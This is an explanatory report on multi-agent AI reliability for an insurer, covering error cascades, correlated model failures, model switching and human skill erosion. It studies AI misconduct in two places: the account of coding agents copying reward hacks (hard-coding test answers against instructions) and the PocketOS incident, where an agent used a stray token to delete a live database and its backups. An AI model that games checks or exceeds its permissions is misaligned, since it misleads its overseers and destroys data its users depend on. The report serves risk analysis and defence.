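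Cutting links between agents seems an obvious way to limit the spread of an error. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) connected six copies of the model Grok 4.3, gave one a false answer, and counted how many of its neighbours (the copies linked directly to it) adopted that answer. The average was 0.67 with two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. On average, a third of the neighbours adopted the error in every layout, so the additional spread came entirely from the additional links.

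The researchers had effectively fixed that third in advance by telling each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbour's report were, and the model followed those numbers exactly. The experiment therefore shows the effect of links but doesn't measure how readily agents believe false reports. Links also let agents compare independent answers, a benefit a firm loses if it cuts too many of them. Niu and colleagues calculate that if each agent is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours before a majority vote is right 90% of the time.

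### When several agents catch more errors than one

An error that starts in a central agent is dangerous, but a central agent can also stop other agents' errors from spreading. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and layout. In the simplest team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. This design amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent, compared with 4.4 times in teams where a coordinating agent checked the others' work.

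These two numbers measure the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, which the researchers estimated from logs, not the number of wrong results. Single agents completed 46.6% of their tasks, coordinated teams 46.3%, and teams without any checking 37.0%. The unchecked teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, not 17 times. Errors did not spread between agents in those teams, because the agents never read one another's work. Their mistakes went into the final result uncaught. In the researchers' statistical analysis, error amplification by itself had no significant effect on performance.

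The same experiments are the best evidence that a team can be more accurate than one agent. When a coordinator or fellow agents checked the work, teams made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Checking worked especially well in financial analysis because the results were numbers in a standard form, as an insurer's results often are.

Fewer factual errors didn't always mean better work overall. Coordinated teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. They scored 50% lower on a planning task in which each step depended on the one before. The teams needed about 28 rounds of reasoning per task, compared with seven for a single agent. Handling a claim involves both kinds of work, because agents could examine the photographs and the police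 report at the same time, but the decision has to wait for both.

Kim and colleagues' finding is compatible with that of Xie and colleagues, who saw an error spread from the hub through the whole system, because a coordinator can correct the agents below it but in many designs nobody corrects the coordinator's own errors. If the insurer can do only one thorough check, it should probably check the output of the agent that all the others rely on.

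Having several agents vote gives only limited protection against one agent's error. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a test in which three agents voted on the hazards in a system. Voting protected against the weakest agent but did not clearly outperform the best one. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots and therefore vote for the same mistake.

Better models may not solve the problem either. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models reached almost total consensus and corrected few errors, while small models stayed more independent. One explanation it offers is that capable models argue more persuasively, even for wrong answers. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the largest model was the most accurate in every layout when nobody had tampered with the input, but its teams still lost 21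 to 33 points to a shared error.

### Cheating can spread too

Agents can also pick up a way of working from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report a problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test, for instance by writing code that just returned the expected answer.

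Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Among agents shown a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those shown only honest work. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

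Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from influencing other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Agents can still learn a method that passes the test from a rejected cheat. When Vaid left an accepted cheat in the record but added a note that an audit had reversed the decision, cheating fell from 96% to 68%.

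Warnings worked well if they came early. When an honest agent warned the team chat about a cheat that the system had not yet labelled, 20% of agents cheated. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Starting with a new agent also helped. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on their next problem 70% of the time. New agents that received only the previous agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% among agents that had not seen a cheat on their first problem.

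Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and honest code could never pass, which gave the models an unusually strong incentive to cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The results are strong evidence that some models copy cheating in programming tasks, but weaker evidence about other work.

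Still, something similar could happen at the insurer. Suppose many copies of the deciding agent share a record of approved claims, and one copy gets a claim past the payment checker by marking a missing police report as received. If the others start doing the same, the approval rate rises and every claim appears to be in order. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. For the insurer, this could mean checking a sample of approved claims against the original documents.

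### The PocketOS deletion

A single agent can do great damage if nothing slows it down. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their reservations, payments and vehicles. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the incident to 24 April 2026, when a coding agent called Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the company's system. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and its backups with a single command to Railway, the company that hosted them.

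The agent had found an access token, which is a password for software, in a stored file. PocketOS had created the token for managing its web domains, but it also gave access to the command that deleted data. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation, and it stored the backups in the same volume as the database, so deleting the volume removed both. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it listed the safety rules it had broken, so written rules had evidently not been enough to prevent the deletion.

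Railway recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and Railway confirmed it, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Before the recovery, the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old.

Crane wrote that the command deleted PocketOS's own backups. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, describes a blog post in which Railway said that PocketOS had set up no backups and that the data came from disaster backups Railway keeps at a separate site. In both accounts, the data was restored from a copy that PocketOS's token could not delete.

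Railway said, in a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware, that until that week the command "ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it". According to a summary of Railway's post on daily.dev, customers who deleted data by hand through the company's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. After the incident, Railway extended this delay to deletions made by software.

The danger existed without AI. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, a customer had deleted the wrong volume and asked for help in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently. But an agent can find a forgotten token and use it within seconds, before anyone knows it has gone beyond its assigned task.

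No human could have intervened at PocketOS because the agent's decision took effect immediately. The backup offered little protection because the same permission could destroy both it and the original. The insurer can test for both problems by asking what each agent could destroy in ten seconds and whether the backups would survive.

### Controls that loosen the coupling

The simplest control is to delay any action that is hard to reverse, though a delay is useless if nobody checks the pending actions. Railway's 48-hour delay causes its customers very little trouble, since few of them need to erase a database at once. If the insurer holds routine payments overnight, it uses up one of the five working days it has promised. It can't do this for emergency payments, which have to go out within two hours, but it could cap their size. The PocketOS case is good evidence for delays, because the same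 command would now leave two days to cancel it.

Narrower permissions limit the damage any one agent can do. The insurer's reading agent doesn't need to make payments, and none of the insurer's agents should be able to delete backups. But an agent can get round these limits by asking another agent to do what it can't. If the reading agent asks the paying agent to send money, the paying agent will probably treat the request as authorised. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking authority at every sensitive action and giving each agent only the permissions its own task requires. These controls take time to set up, and some legitimate jobs will stall until a person grants a missing permission.

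Reid and colleagues also advise passing work between agents in fixed fields instead of free text. If a claim arrives without an accident date, the empty field stops the process, whereas an agent reading a paragraph might guess the date. This takes little effort and prevents many misunderstandings, but it wouldn't have caught the £12,000 invoice, because that figure fits its field.

To catch that error, something has to compare the figure with evidence from outside the chain, such as the invoice itself. Xie and colleagues built a program that does this for messages between agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed facts. If a claim contradicts the record, the program blocks the message and returns it to the sender for correction. Depending on the setting, it either labels uncertain claims as unverified or looks for evidence about them.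 The researchers tested it against planted false claims and compared it with agents that reviewed their own work. Tokens, in the results below, are the small units of text that a model processes, and a usable result is a finished piece of work without the planted error:

| Method | Runs without the error in the final result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
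| Agents review their own work | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fast setting, uncertain claims labelled | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced setting, extra checks on central agents | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict setting, all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

The balanced setting did almost as well as the strict one using about half the tokens, which supports concentrating checks on the agents that others depend on. An extra minute or two per claim would hardly matter to the insurer. The results may be better than a firm would get, because the researchers built the knowledge base that the program consulted, whereas an insurer has no complete record of what repairs ought to cost.

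Yu and colleagues found another way to use outside evidence with few extra tokens. They gave retrieved documents to one agent, which they chose by measuring how errors moved through the system. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, using 16% more tokens than with no documents. They planted no errors in this test, so it shows that giving evidence to the right agent improves answers in general, but not how well the method would stop a cascade.

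The last control is an automatic stop, such as a rule that halts all payments if the total in any hour exceeds three times the normal amount. A warning alone is not enough. When Xie and colleagues left their program's checks in place but removed its power to block messages or send them back, only 3% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2% with no protection. The stop must also reach every agent involved. Reid and colleagues warn that when an agent has started other agents to help it, those may keep running after someone shuts down the first.

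None of these experiments tested stops based on unusual payment totals, so the insurer would have to find a sensible limit by trial. Too high a limit lets an hour of wrong payments through, while too low a limit will halt payments after every big storm, when claims rise for legitimate reasons and the 20 staff are least able to take over.

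## Do several models or suppliers give real backup?

An insurer that would rather not depend on 20 people in an emergency can pay for a second AI model. It can take over when the usual model is down, and it can check the usual model's decisions. A model that does one of these jobs well may still do the other poorly.

Suppose the insurer's agents run on Claude, which the firm buys directly from Anthropic. Amazon's cloud service also sells Claude, so a contract with Amazon would let the firm keep processing claims during many of Anthropic's outages, with hardly any change to the agents' instructions. But the Amazon copy would be nearly useless for checking the agents' work, because the same model would tend to misread the same invoices. A model from another company is more likely to catch Claude's mistakes, but switching to it takes more work. It may also make many of the same mistakes as Claude,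 even if it keeps working during an outage.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose two models each make a mistake on 2% of claims. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.04% of claims, or 4 in 10,000. If their errors are correlated, they are wrong on the same claims more often than chance would produce. For two systems that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have correlation r, the chance that both fail is:

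p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The p² is what independence would give, and the rest comes from the correlation. An r of 0 means that the failures are independent, and an r of 1 means that the two systems always fail together. With p = 2% and r = 0.3:

0.02² + 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0063, or 0.63%

This is about 16 times the figure for independent models. The formula works for outages too, with p as the share of time each service is down. The table assumes that each model is wrong on 2% of claims and down 0.5% of the time:

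| Correlation | Claims both models get wrong | Share of one model's mistakes that the other avoids | Time both are down in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 98% | 13 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 88% | 4.6 hours |
| 0.3 | 0.63% | 69% | 13 hours |
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 44 hours |

Correlated outages usually come from a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail for the same reason, such as a fault in a data centre that two suppliers use. Mistakes can be correlated without a shared fault, because some cases are hard for every model. Suppose that 10% of a firm's claims are hard, and that each of two models gets 20% of the hard ones wrong and all the easy ones right. Each model is then wrong on 2% of all claims. Even if the models err independently on the hard claims, both are wrong on 0.4% of all claims, ten times the 0.04% the firm would get by multiplying 2% by 2%.

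### How alike are models' mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

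Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or were built on the same design. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on over 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

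These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r describes how often both are wrong. The insurer needs to know both. If two models estimate repair costs and r is 0.3, both are wrong on 0.63% of claims. If they then give the same wrong figure 60% of the time, about 0.38% of claims go through with a matching error, and the rest of the claims they both get wrong show up as disagreements. But if the models only approve or reject claims, there is just one wrong answer, so two wrong models always agree and the errors on all 0.63% of claims go unnoticed.

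Shared mistakes also lead a model to overrate the models it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, models less accurate than the marker scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with it were marked correct.

Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this comes from surprises rather than shared blind spots, since all sensible forecasters look wrong when something unlikely happens. But Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, who face the same surprises, so the models do seem unusually alike. The 0.77 doesn't fit the formula for joint failure, because it compares errors in probability estimates rather than outright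 failures.

Shared training data is one likely reason that models fail together. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, show mathematically when training more models on the same data can help. If a model fails on a case because of chance events in its own training, another model trained on the same data may well get it right. But if the data contain no example of a rare kind of case, all the models may fail on it. Suppose one in 1,000 of an insurer's claims involves a thatched roof. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen training claims include no thatched roof is 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 5,000 claims it falls to 0.7%. If the training data lack such claims, the insurer needs more data, and a third or fourth model would add little.

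A different brand is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model will make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) looks for a better guide. The researchers collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers with a similar structure shrink more. They corrected for the answers' length and the characters in them, then checked which models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

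Models whose answers differed more in structure shared fewer mistakes on all ten sets, though the average correlation was modest (−0.22). Once the researchers accounted for structure, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes. When groups of five models voted, groups chosen for the varied structure of their answers got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar accuracy. A firm could use structural difference to shortlist a second model without marking any answers, but nobody has yet shown that this works for agents that use tools.

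### From Knight and Leveson to coding agents

Software engineers worked on this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students did not discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in difficult geometry.

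Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five coding tools running 23 AI models between them. The agents made 69 attempts in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

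Many of the agents' programs contained the same mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. The faulty programs instead calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger. This mistake occurred in all three languages and in several companies' tools. The students' programs had also failed together on geometry forty years earlier.

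When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. This overstates the usual benefit, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. A vote easily overrules one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that most voters share. The worst groups still failed 419 times, presumably because two programs with the circle mistake outvoted one without it.

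Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of work, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Average reliability rose from 88% for a single program to 91% for a majority vote of five. If the programs had failed independently, it would have reached roughly 95%, so voting achieved 44% of the possible gain. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24%. Programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed, so voting gave the least protection in unusual cases, where a firm might particularly want it.

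No combination of models beat the best single one. The strongest pair reached 97%, while its better member reached 98% alone. A firm with one excellent model and several mediocre ones may therefore do better using the excellent one alone than having them all vote.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures were less alike, whereas Kim and colleagues found the opposite on the leaderboards. The kind of test may explain the difference. Weak models often made the same simple programming errors, which strong models avoided. Strong models miss few easy multiple-choice questions, and some of the "errors" they share may be mistakes in the answer key. Neither study included the best models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models fail together more or less often than earlier ones.

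### What an imperfect second opinion is worth

A second model can be useful even if it isn't independent of the first. At a correlation of 0.3, the second model is still right on 69% of the claims that the first gets wrong, which is a large improvement for a firm with no other check.

One drawback of using a second model is that staff must settle its disagreements with the first. At the same correlation, exactly one of the two models is wrong on about 2.7% of claims. If the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, its staff would have about 2,700 disagreements to settle, or 11 every working day, and the usual model would have been right in half of them. Twenty people could manage this, but not if each model were wrong on 10% of claims, because the models would then disagree on about one claim in eight.

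The insurer can measure how independent its checker is instead of guessing from the models' brands. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes comparing how often the checker misses the deciding agent's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted from elsewhere. Suppose the insurer's payment checker misses 10% of planted mistakes but 30% of the deciding agent's. The ratio is 3, so the checker is three times as likely to miss the agent's mistakes, the ones it is there to catch. A ratio of 1 would mean the two fail independently. The insurer has to repeat the test whenever either model changes, because the result applies only to the pair tested.

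### What it takes to switch

A model that takes over in an outage has to do the whole job, in the right format and with the right permissions. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the software company Verint replaced the model behind a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The old model was about to be retired, which happens to models in Verint's products roughly once a year. Verint first ruled out many models because of bias, licensing, cost or where they would process customers' data, then tested the remaining 11.

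Two of the 11 models couldn't reliably produce the output format that Verint's software needed. Three weren't clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow. Of the five left, the most accurate was unavailable in three of the four non-US regions Verint compared. Only one model was available in all four, but it couldn't process files, so Verint chose a second model for that work. A firm that starts this search during an outage won't finish it in time.

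Verint had less trouble with the written instructions, or prompts, than it expected. On one of the new models, the old prompt worked about as well as versions rewritten for that model. Other tests give mixed results. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes an application whose prompts grew from a few lines to a page when its developers moved it from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 cases in which a prompt tuned for one model was used unchanged on another. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of them and fell in 16. In a similar test with 11 models, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4%.

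An agent may also keep following its rules fairly well after it moves to another model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), an agent followed its rules at least 93% of the time on each of three models, even after the researchers had pressured it to break them. The rates on any two models differed by at most 3.3 percentage points. Most of these effects are small, but the insurer can't know in advance whether switching between its own two models will cause a large one. Before an outage, the insurer also has to give the new model access to the claims database and bank link, and test whether it uses them correctly.

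An outage can also interrupt an agent partway through a task, leaving a backup model to continue another model's work. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model start a conversation and another write the last reply. They compared this with letting the second model handle the whole conversation. On a test of following instructions that build up over a conversation, the effect of switching ranged from a loss of about 8 percentage points in the success rate to a gain of 13. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse when it took over from GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano did better when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers, most of whom work at the bank NatWest, recommend replaying old conversations through a fallback model before relying on it.

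One reason for these changes is that a model copies habits from the record it inherits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through shopping, travel-planning and search tasks. When a large model took over from a small one on the shopping tasks, it mentioned checking its work almost as rarely as the small model did. Across all three kinds of task, the large model completed 23.7% of the remaining work with the small model's full record and 29.9% with a summary, which was still less than when it had done everything itself. When the small model took over, a summary instead lowered completion, from 28.6% with the large model's full record to 14.7%.

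So if the insurer's backup is weaker than its usual model, the insurer should probably give the backup the full record when the outage begins, and give the usual model a summary of the backup's work when it returns.

Switching models can also make an agent's long-term notes less useful. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models read each other's notes. Compared with a model reading its own notes, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points in one direction and fell by 13.3 in the other, probably because one model's notes left out more of the evidence. When the models stored facts in a fixed format instead, accuracy barely changed. The researchers then tried to repair the notes so that the new model would do at least 90% as well as with its own. They failed in all 48 cases when they had only the notes, but succeeded in 34 of 48 in one direction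 when they had kept the original history. The insurer should keep its original documents and messages even if its agents seem to need only the notes.

A tested fallback also needs spare capacity at the second supplier. Suppose two suppliers of equal size each run at 80% of capacity. If one fails and all its customers move to the other, demand there will reach 160% of capacity. The insurer could protect itself by contracting for reserved capacity, but it would pay for that capacity all year and use it for perhaps a few days. A cheaper option is to reserve only enough for emergency claims and let routine ones wait.

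The firm also has to check whether its suppliers depend on the same infrastructure. Anthropic rents a data centre from the owner of Grok, so Grok would be a doubtful backup for Claude. Customers still can't tell whether the outages of 3 September 2026 had a shared cause. Sending a small share of real claims through the backup every day would show whether it works in normal conditions, but not whether both services can fail together.

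### When a different kind of check adds more

A second model adds the least backup when both models would be wrong for the same reason, such as a forged invoice or an ambiguous rule. In those cases the firm needs a different kind of check.

The cheapest check is a fixed rule in ordinary software. A program that adds up the lines of an invoice and compares the sum with the total would catch the £1,200 invoice that the reading agent recorded as £12,000, as long as the agent had read the separate lines correctly. The program has no training data to share with a model. A formal proof goes further by showing mathematically that software meets a written requirement for every possible input. The insurer could use one to ensure that no change by its fourth agent ever allows a payment above the policy limit. These checks are independent of the models, but Ghanem points out that their coverage is limited,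 because they find only the kinds of error that somebody wrote them to find. The sum check, for example, would miss an invoice for repairs that never happened if its lines matched its total.

Five models that read the same forged invoice may all approve it. To catch the forgery, someone has to get new evidence, for example by phoning the customer or sending an engineer to look at the car. A visit would settle the question, but visits are expensive, so the insurer would have to keep them for large claims and a random sample of small ones.

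A person adds most when the requirement may be wrong or unclear. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, some programs failed because the specification left open how to measure an angle. The insurer's policy might say that customers must report water damage within 30 days, without saying whether the 30 days start when the pipe leaks or when the customer notices. Several models could agree on one reading, and a formal proof could confirm that the software applies it, even though the firm meant the other. Ghanem argues that no automatic check can decide what a rule should require, and that the people responsible for the rule must decide this.

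People aren't automatically independent of the AI either. A reviewer who sees the agent's decision first may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own judgement before they see it. The insurer could hide the agent's decision until a member of staff has entered their own, but the comparison is useful only if staff can still judge a claim without help.

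## How does an organisation lose the ability to do the work itself?

Staff who stop settling ordinary claims may gradually lose the ability to judge them. This is called skill erosion, the decline of people's ability to do or check a task without the automated system. The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about operators in industrial plants.

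Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But the routine work they gave up had kept them in practice, so an experienced operator who has spent the last few years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

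Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice would achieve much. Operators who ran a plant by hand also knew its current state, and some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over from a computer in a hurry doesn't have time to do that.

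Bainbridge warned that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may therefore need the most spending on training.

The argument only partly fits the insurer. Its 20 staff settle disputes and unusual claims every day rather than just watching the agents, so they may well be better at hard cases than the old department was. But they are losing speed on ordinary claims, and perhaps their sense of what a normal garage bill looks like, which helps a claims handler spot an odd one. New recruits will also have no easy claims to learn on.

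### The accounting firm

Something close to what Bainbridge described happened at a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) was written while the firm was still recovering and describes its troubles. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) adds later interviews and a theory of the causes.

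The firm kept the books of other companies, including energy companies with a lot of expensive equipment. Accountants record the equipment's yearly loss of value as depreciation. A Finnish company may report one amount of depreciation in its accounts and another to the tax office, so someone has to track the difference from year to year. If nobody does, the gap between the two sets of figures grows and becomes hard to explain. There is little official guidance, and accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

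In 2008 the firm began using software that did nearly all of this. An accountant entered an asset's cost and depreciation method. The software calculated both amounts, tracked the difference and filled in a form that looked exactly like the tax office's own. Its makers updated it whenever the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and one accountant just pasted them into the replies. Errors in the firm's tax reports had been frequent, and the software eliminated them.

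Managers withdrew the old software in 2015 because they wanted the whole company on one accounting system. The new system had no equivalent function, so the accountants had to do the work in Excel. They had asked for some features to be carried over, but they couldn't say exactly which, because they didn't know everything the old software did. The planners left out the function that allocated depreciation differences because they thought it was a "luxury feature".

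Nobody made the allocations by hand either. The papers and the employees they quote differ on how long this lasted, from several months to two years. Then clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets didn't match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures at all. The accountants couldn't correct the figures themselves, so the firm had to hire consultants from the old software's maker, who traced the differences and produced correct tax reports. One accountant thought the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

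The staff then relearned the work. They opened old client records in an offline version of the withdrawn software and worked out its method from its results. They read its manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm held workshops on example cases, sent people on Chamber of Commerce courses, and this time made attendance compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, the staff's skills were clearly improving. One accountant who used to do a little of this work alongside her other work now spent most of her time on it.

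Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, and they described the loss from memory, so nobody knows exactly what they could do beforehand. One accountant had never done the work without the software, and so had no earlier skill to lose. Any change of system would have caused some trouble, but an unfamiliar system doesn't explain why professional accountants didn't know that the allocations had to be made.

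### Reliance and complacency

People can make a burdensome task easier by getting better at it, which takes time and effort, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't object to the software, but they warn that if it hardly ever fails, people start to assume that all is well and check it less, which is known as complacency. They then get less practice and their skill declines. Doing the task themselves would now be harder than before, so the software seems even more necessary and they rely on it more.

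Complacency weakened three parts of careful work at the firm:

- **Awareness of the activity** means knowing what steps the work involves. The accountants stopped thinking about what happened behind the screen and rarely opened the feature that explained the software's calculations.
- **Upkeep of competence** means following changes in the law. One accountant used to tune out during training, because the software's makers would build in the changes anyway.
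- **Assessment of output** means checking reports before they leave. The accountants sent them to the tax office without further examination, although they were legally responsible for them.

A second loop involved the managers. The firm was getting more done with the same people and had no complaints, so managers saw no reason to require staff to maintain their skills. They sent one accountant, the software's "key user", to outside courses and relied on that person to teach the others. Managers encouraged the rest to attend but never tested their knowledge.

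There was very little for anyone to notice, so it seems unfair to call this negligence. The tax office had stopped complaining because the reports were correct, and the loss of a skill doesn't show until someone needs it. The explanation feature may even have made matters worse, since the accountants felt they could look up the method whenever they wanted. An insurer whose AI agents write out the reasons for every decision could easily come to rely on those explanations in the same way.

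Skill is hard to measure directly, but managers can look for some warning signs in the three parts of careful work. For example, a manager can ask where a figure came from. The head of the accounting department asked this and was told that it came from the software's report.

### From employees to the organisation

The accounting firm's employees fell out of practice, and then the firm lost the key user, who was supposed to keep them up to date. The key user disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards. Departures do more damage as a team shrinks. When one of the insurer's 20 staff resigns, the insurer loses 5% of the people who can settle a claim by hand, and perhaps the only one who understands farm buildings.

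Much of what experienced employees know is undocumented. New employees learn it by working beside them and asking why they rang a particular garage or ignored a particular form. If agents take over this shared work, experienced employees may stay for years and still pass on very little.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes the whole process in five steps:

1. AI produces output that looks like a substitute for people's work.
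2. Managers conclude that it has replaced the ability behind the work.
3. They hire less, run leaner teams and depend more on outside suppliers.
4. Hidden costs build up, because people have to check the output, undocumented knowledge disappears and fewer beginners get trained.
5. As many firms do the same, the wider economy becomes more fragile, with fewer ways into skilled work and more power in the hands of a few suppliers.

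Rohde assembled this conceptual argument from other people's research, mostly on software development. Its second step now looks the weakest. Rohde's evidence that AI can't really replace the ability includes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. Models have improved a lot since then, and for some tasks the managers may be right.

A firm can lose resilience even if it is right that software can do the work. The Finnish software did the accountants' work better than they had, but the ability belonged to the supplier, and the firm lost it when it dropped the software. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that, in general, withdrawing an AI system doesn't restore the human ability it displaced. That paper is also conceptual and cites the same accounting firm, so it adds no independent evidence. Even when nothing breaks, a supplier can charge more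 once its customer has forgotten how to manage without it.

Ordinary budgets don't record any of this. The insurer's accounts show how many claims it settled and what each one cost, but not how many people could settle a claim by hand. Rohde points out that the saving from a hiring freeze is visible within the quarter, while nobody can trace a shortage of experts five years later to a single decision.

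### Fewer junior posts

Beginners usually start with the simplest work, which is often what a firm automates first. Suppose it takes five years to train someone to settle the insurer's disputed claims, and two of the 20 staff leave each year. If the firm stops hiring beginners today, it will have ten experts in five years. If it starts hiring again then, its first recruits will be ready in year ten, when the last of the original 20 are leaving.

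Rohde thinks this makes AI different from earlier automation such as cash machines, which took over particular tasks but left other ways into the occupation. AI might also shorten the apprenticeship, for instance by explaining each case to a beginner, which could help the firm recover sooner.

Whether AI is already reducing junior hiring is disputed. Rohde cites press reports of weaker demand for junior programmers, and research that found falling demand for labour in tasks more exposed to AI. But Rohde acknowledges that this research doesn't look at junior programmers separately. The American job market was also weak overall, with payrolls shrinking by 92,000 jobs in February 2026 and unemployment at 4.4%. Employers often cut junior hiring in a slowdown, even without AI.

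Employers' explanations don't establish whether AI caused them to hire less or cut jobs. Salesforce has said that AI reduced its need to hire engineers and customer-service staff, while Microsoft described its cut of about 3% of its workforce in May 2025 as a restructuring. Companies that sell AI, or want to impress investors with it, have a reason to credit it. A better test would compare junior and senior hiring for the same kind of work, in firms that adopted AI early and in similar firms that didn't.

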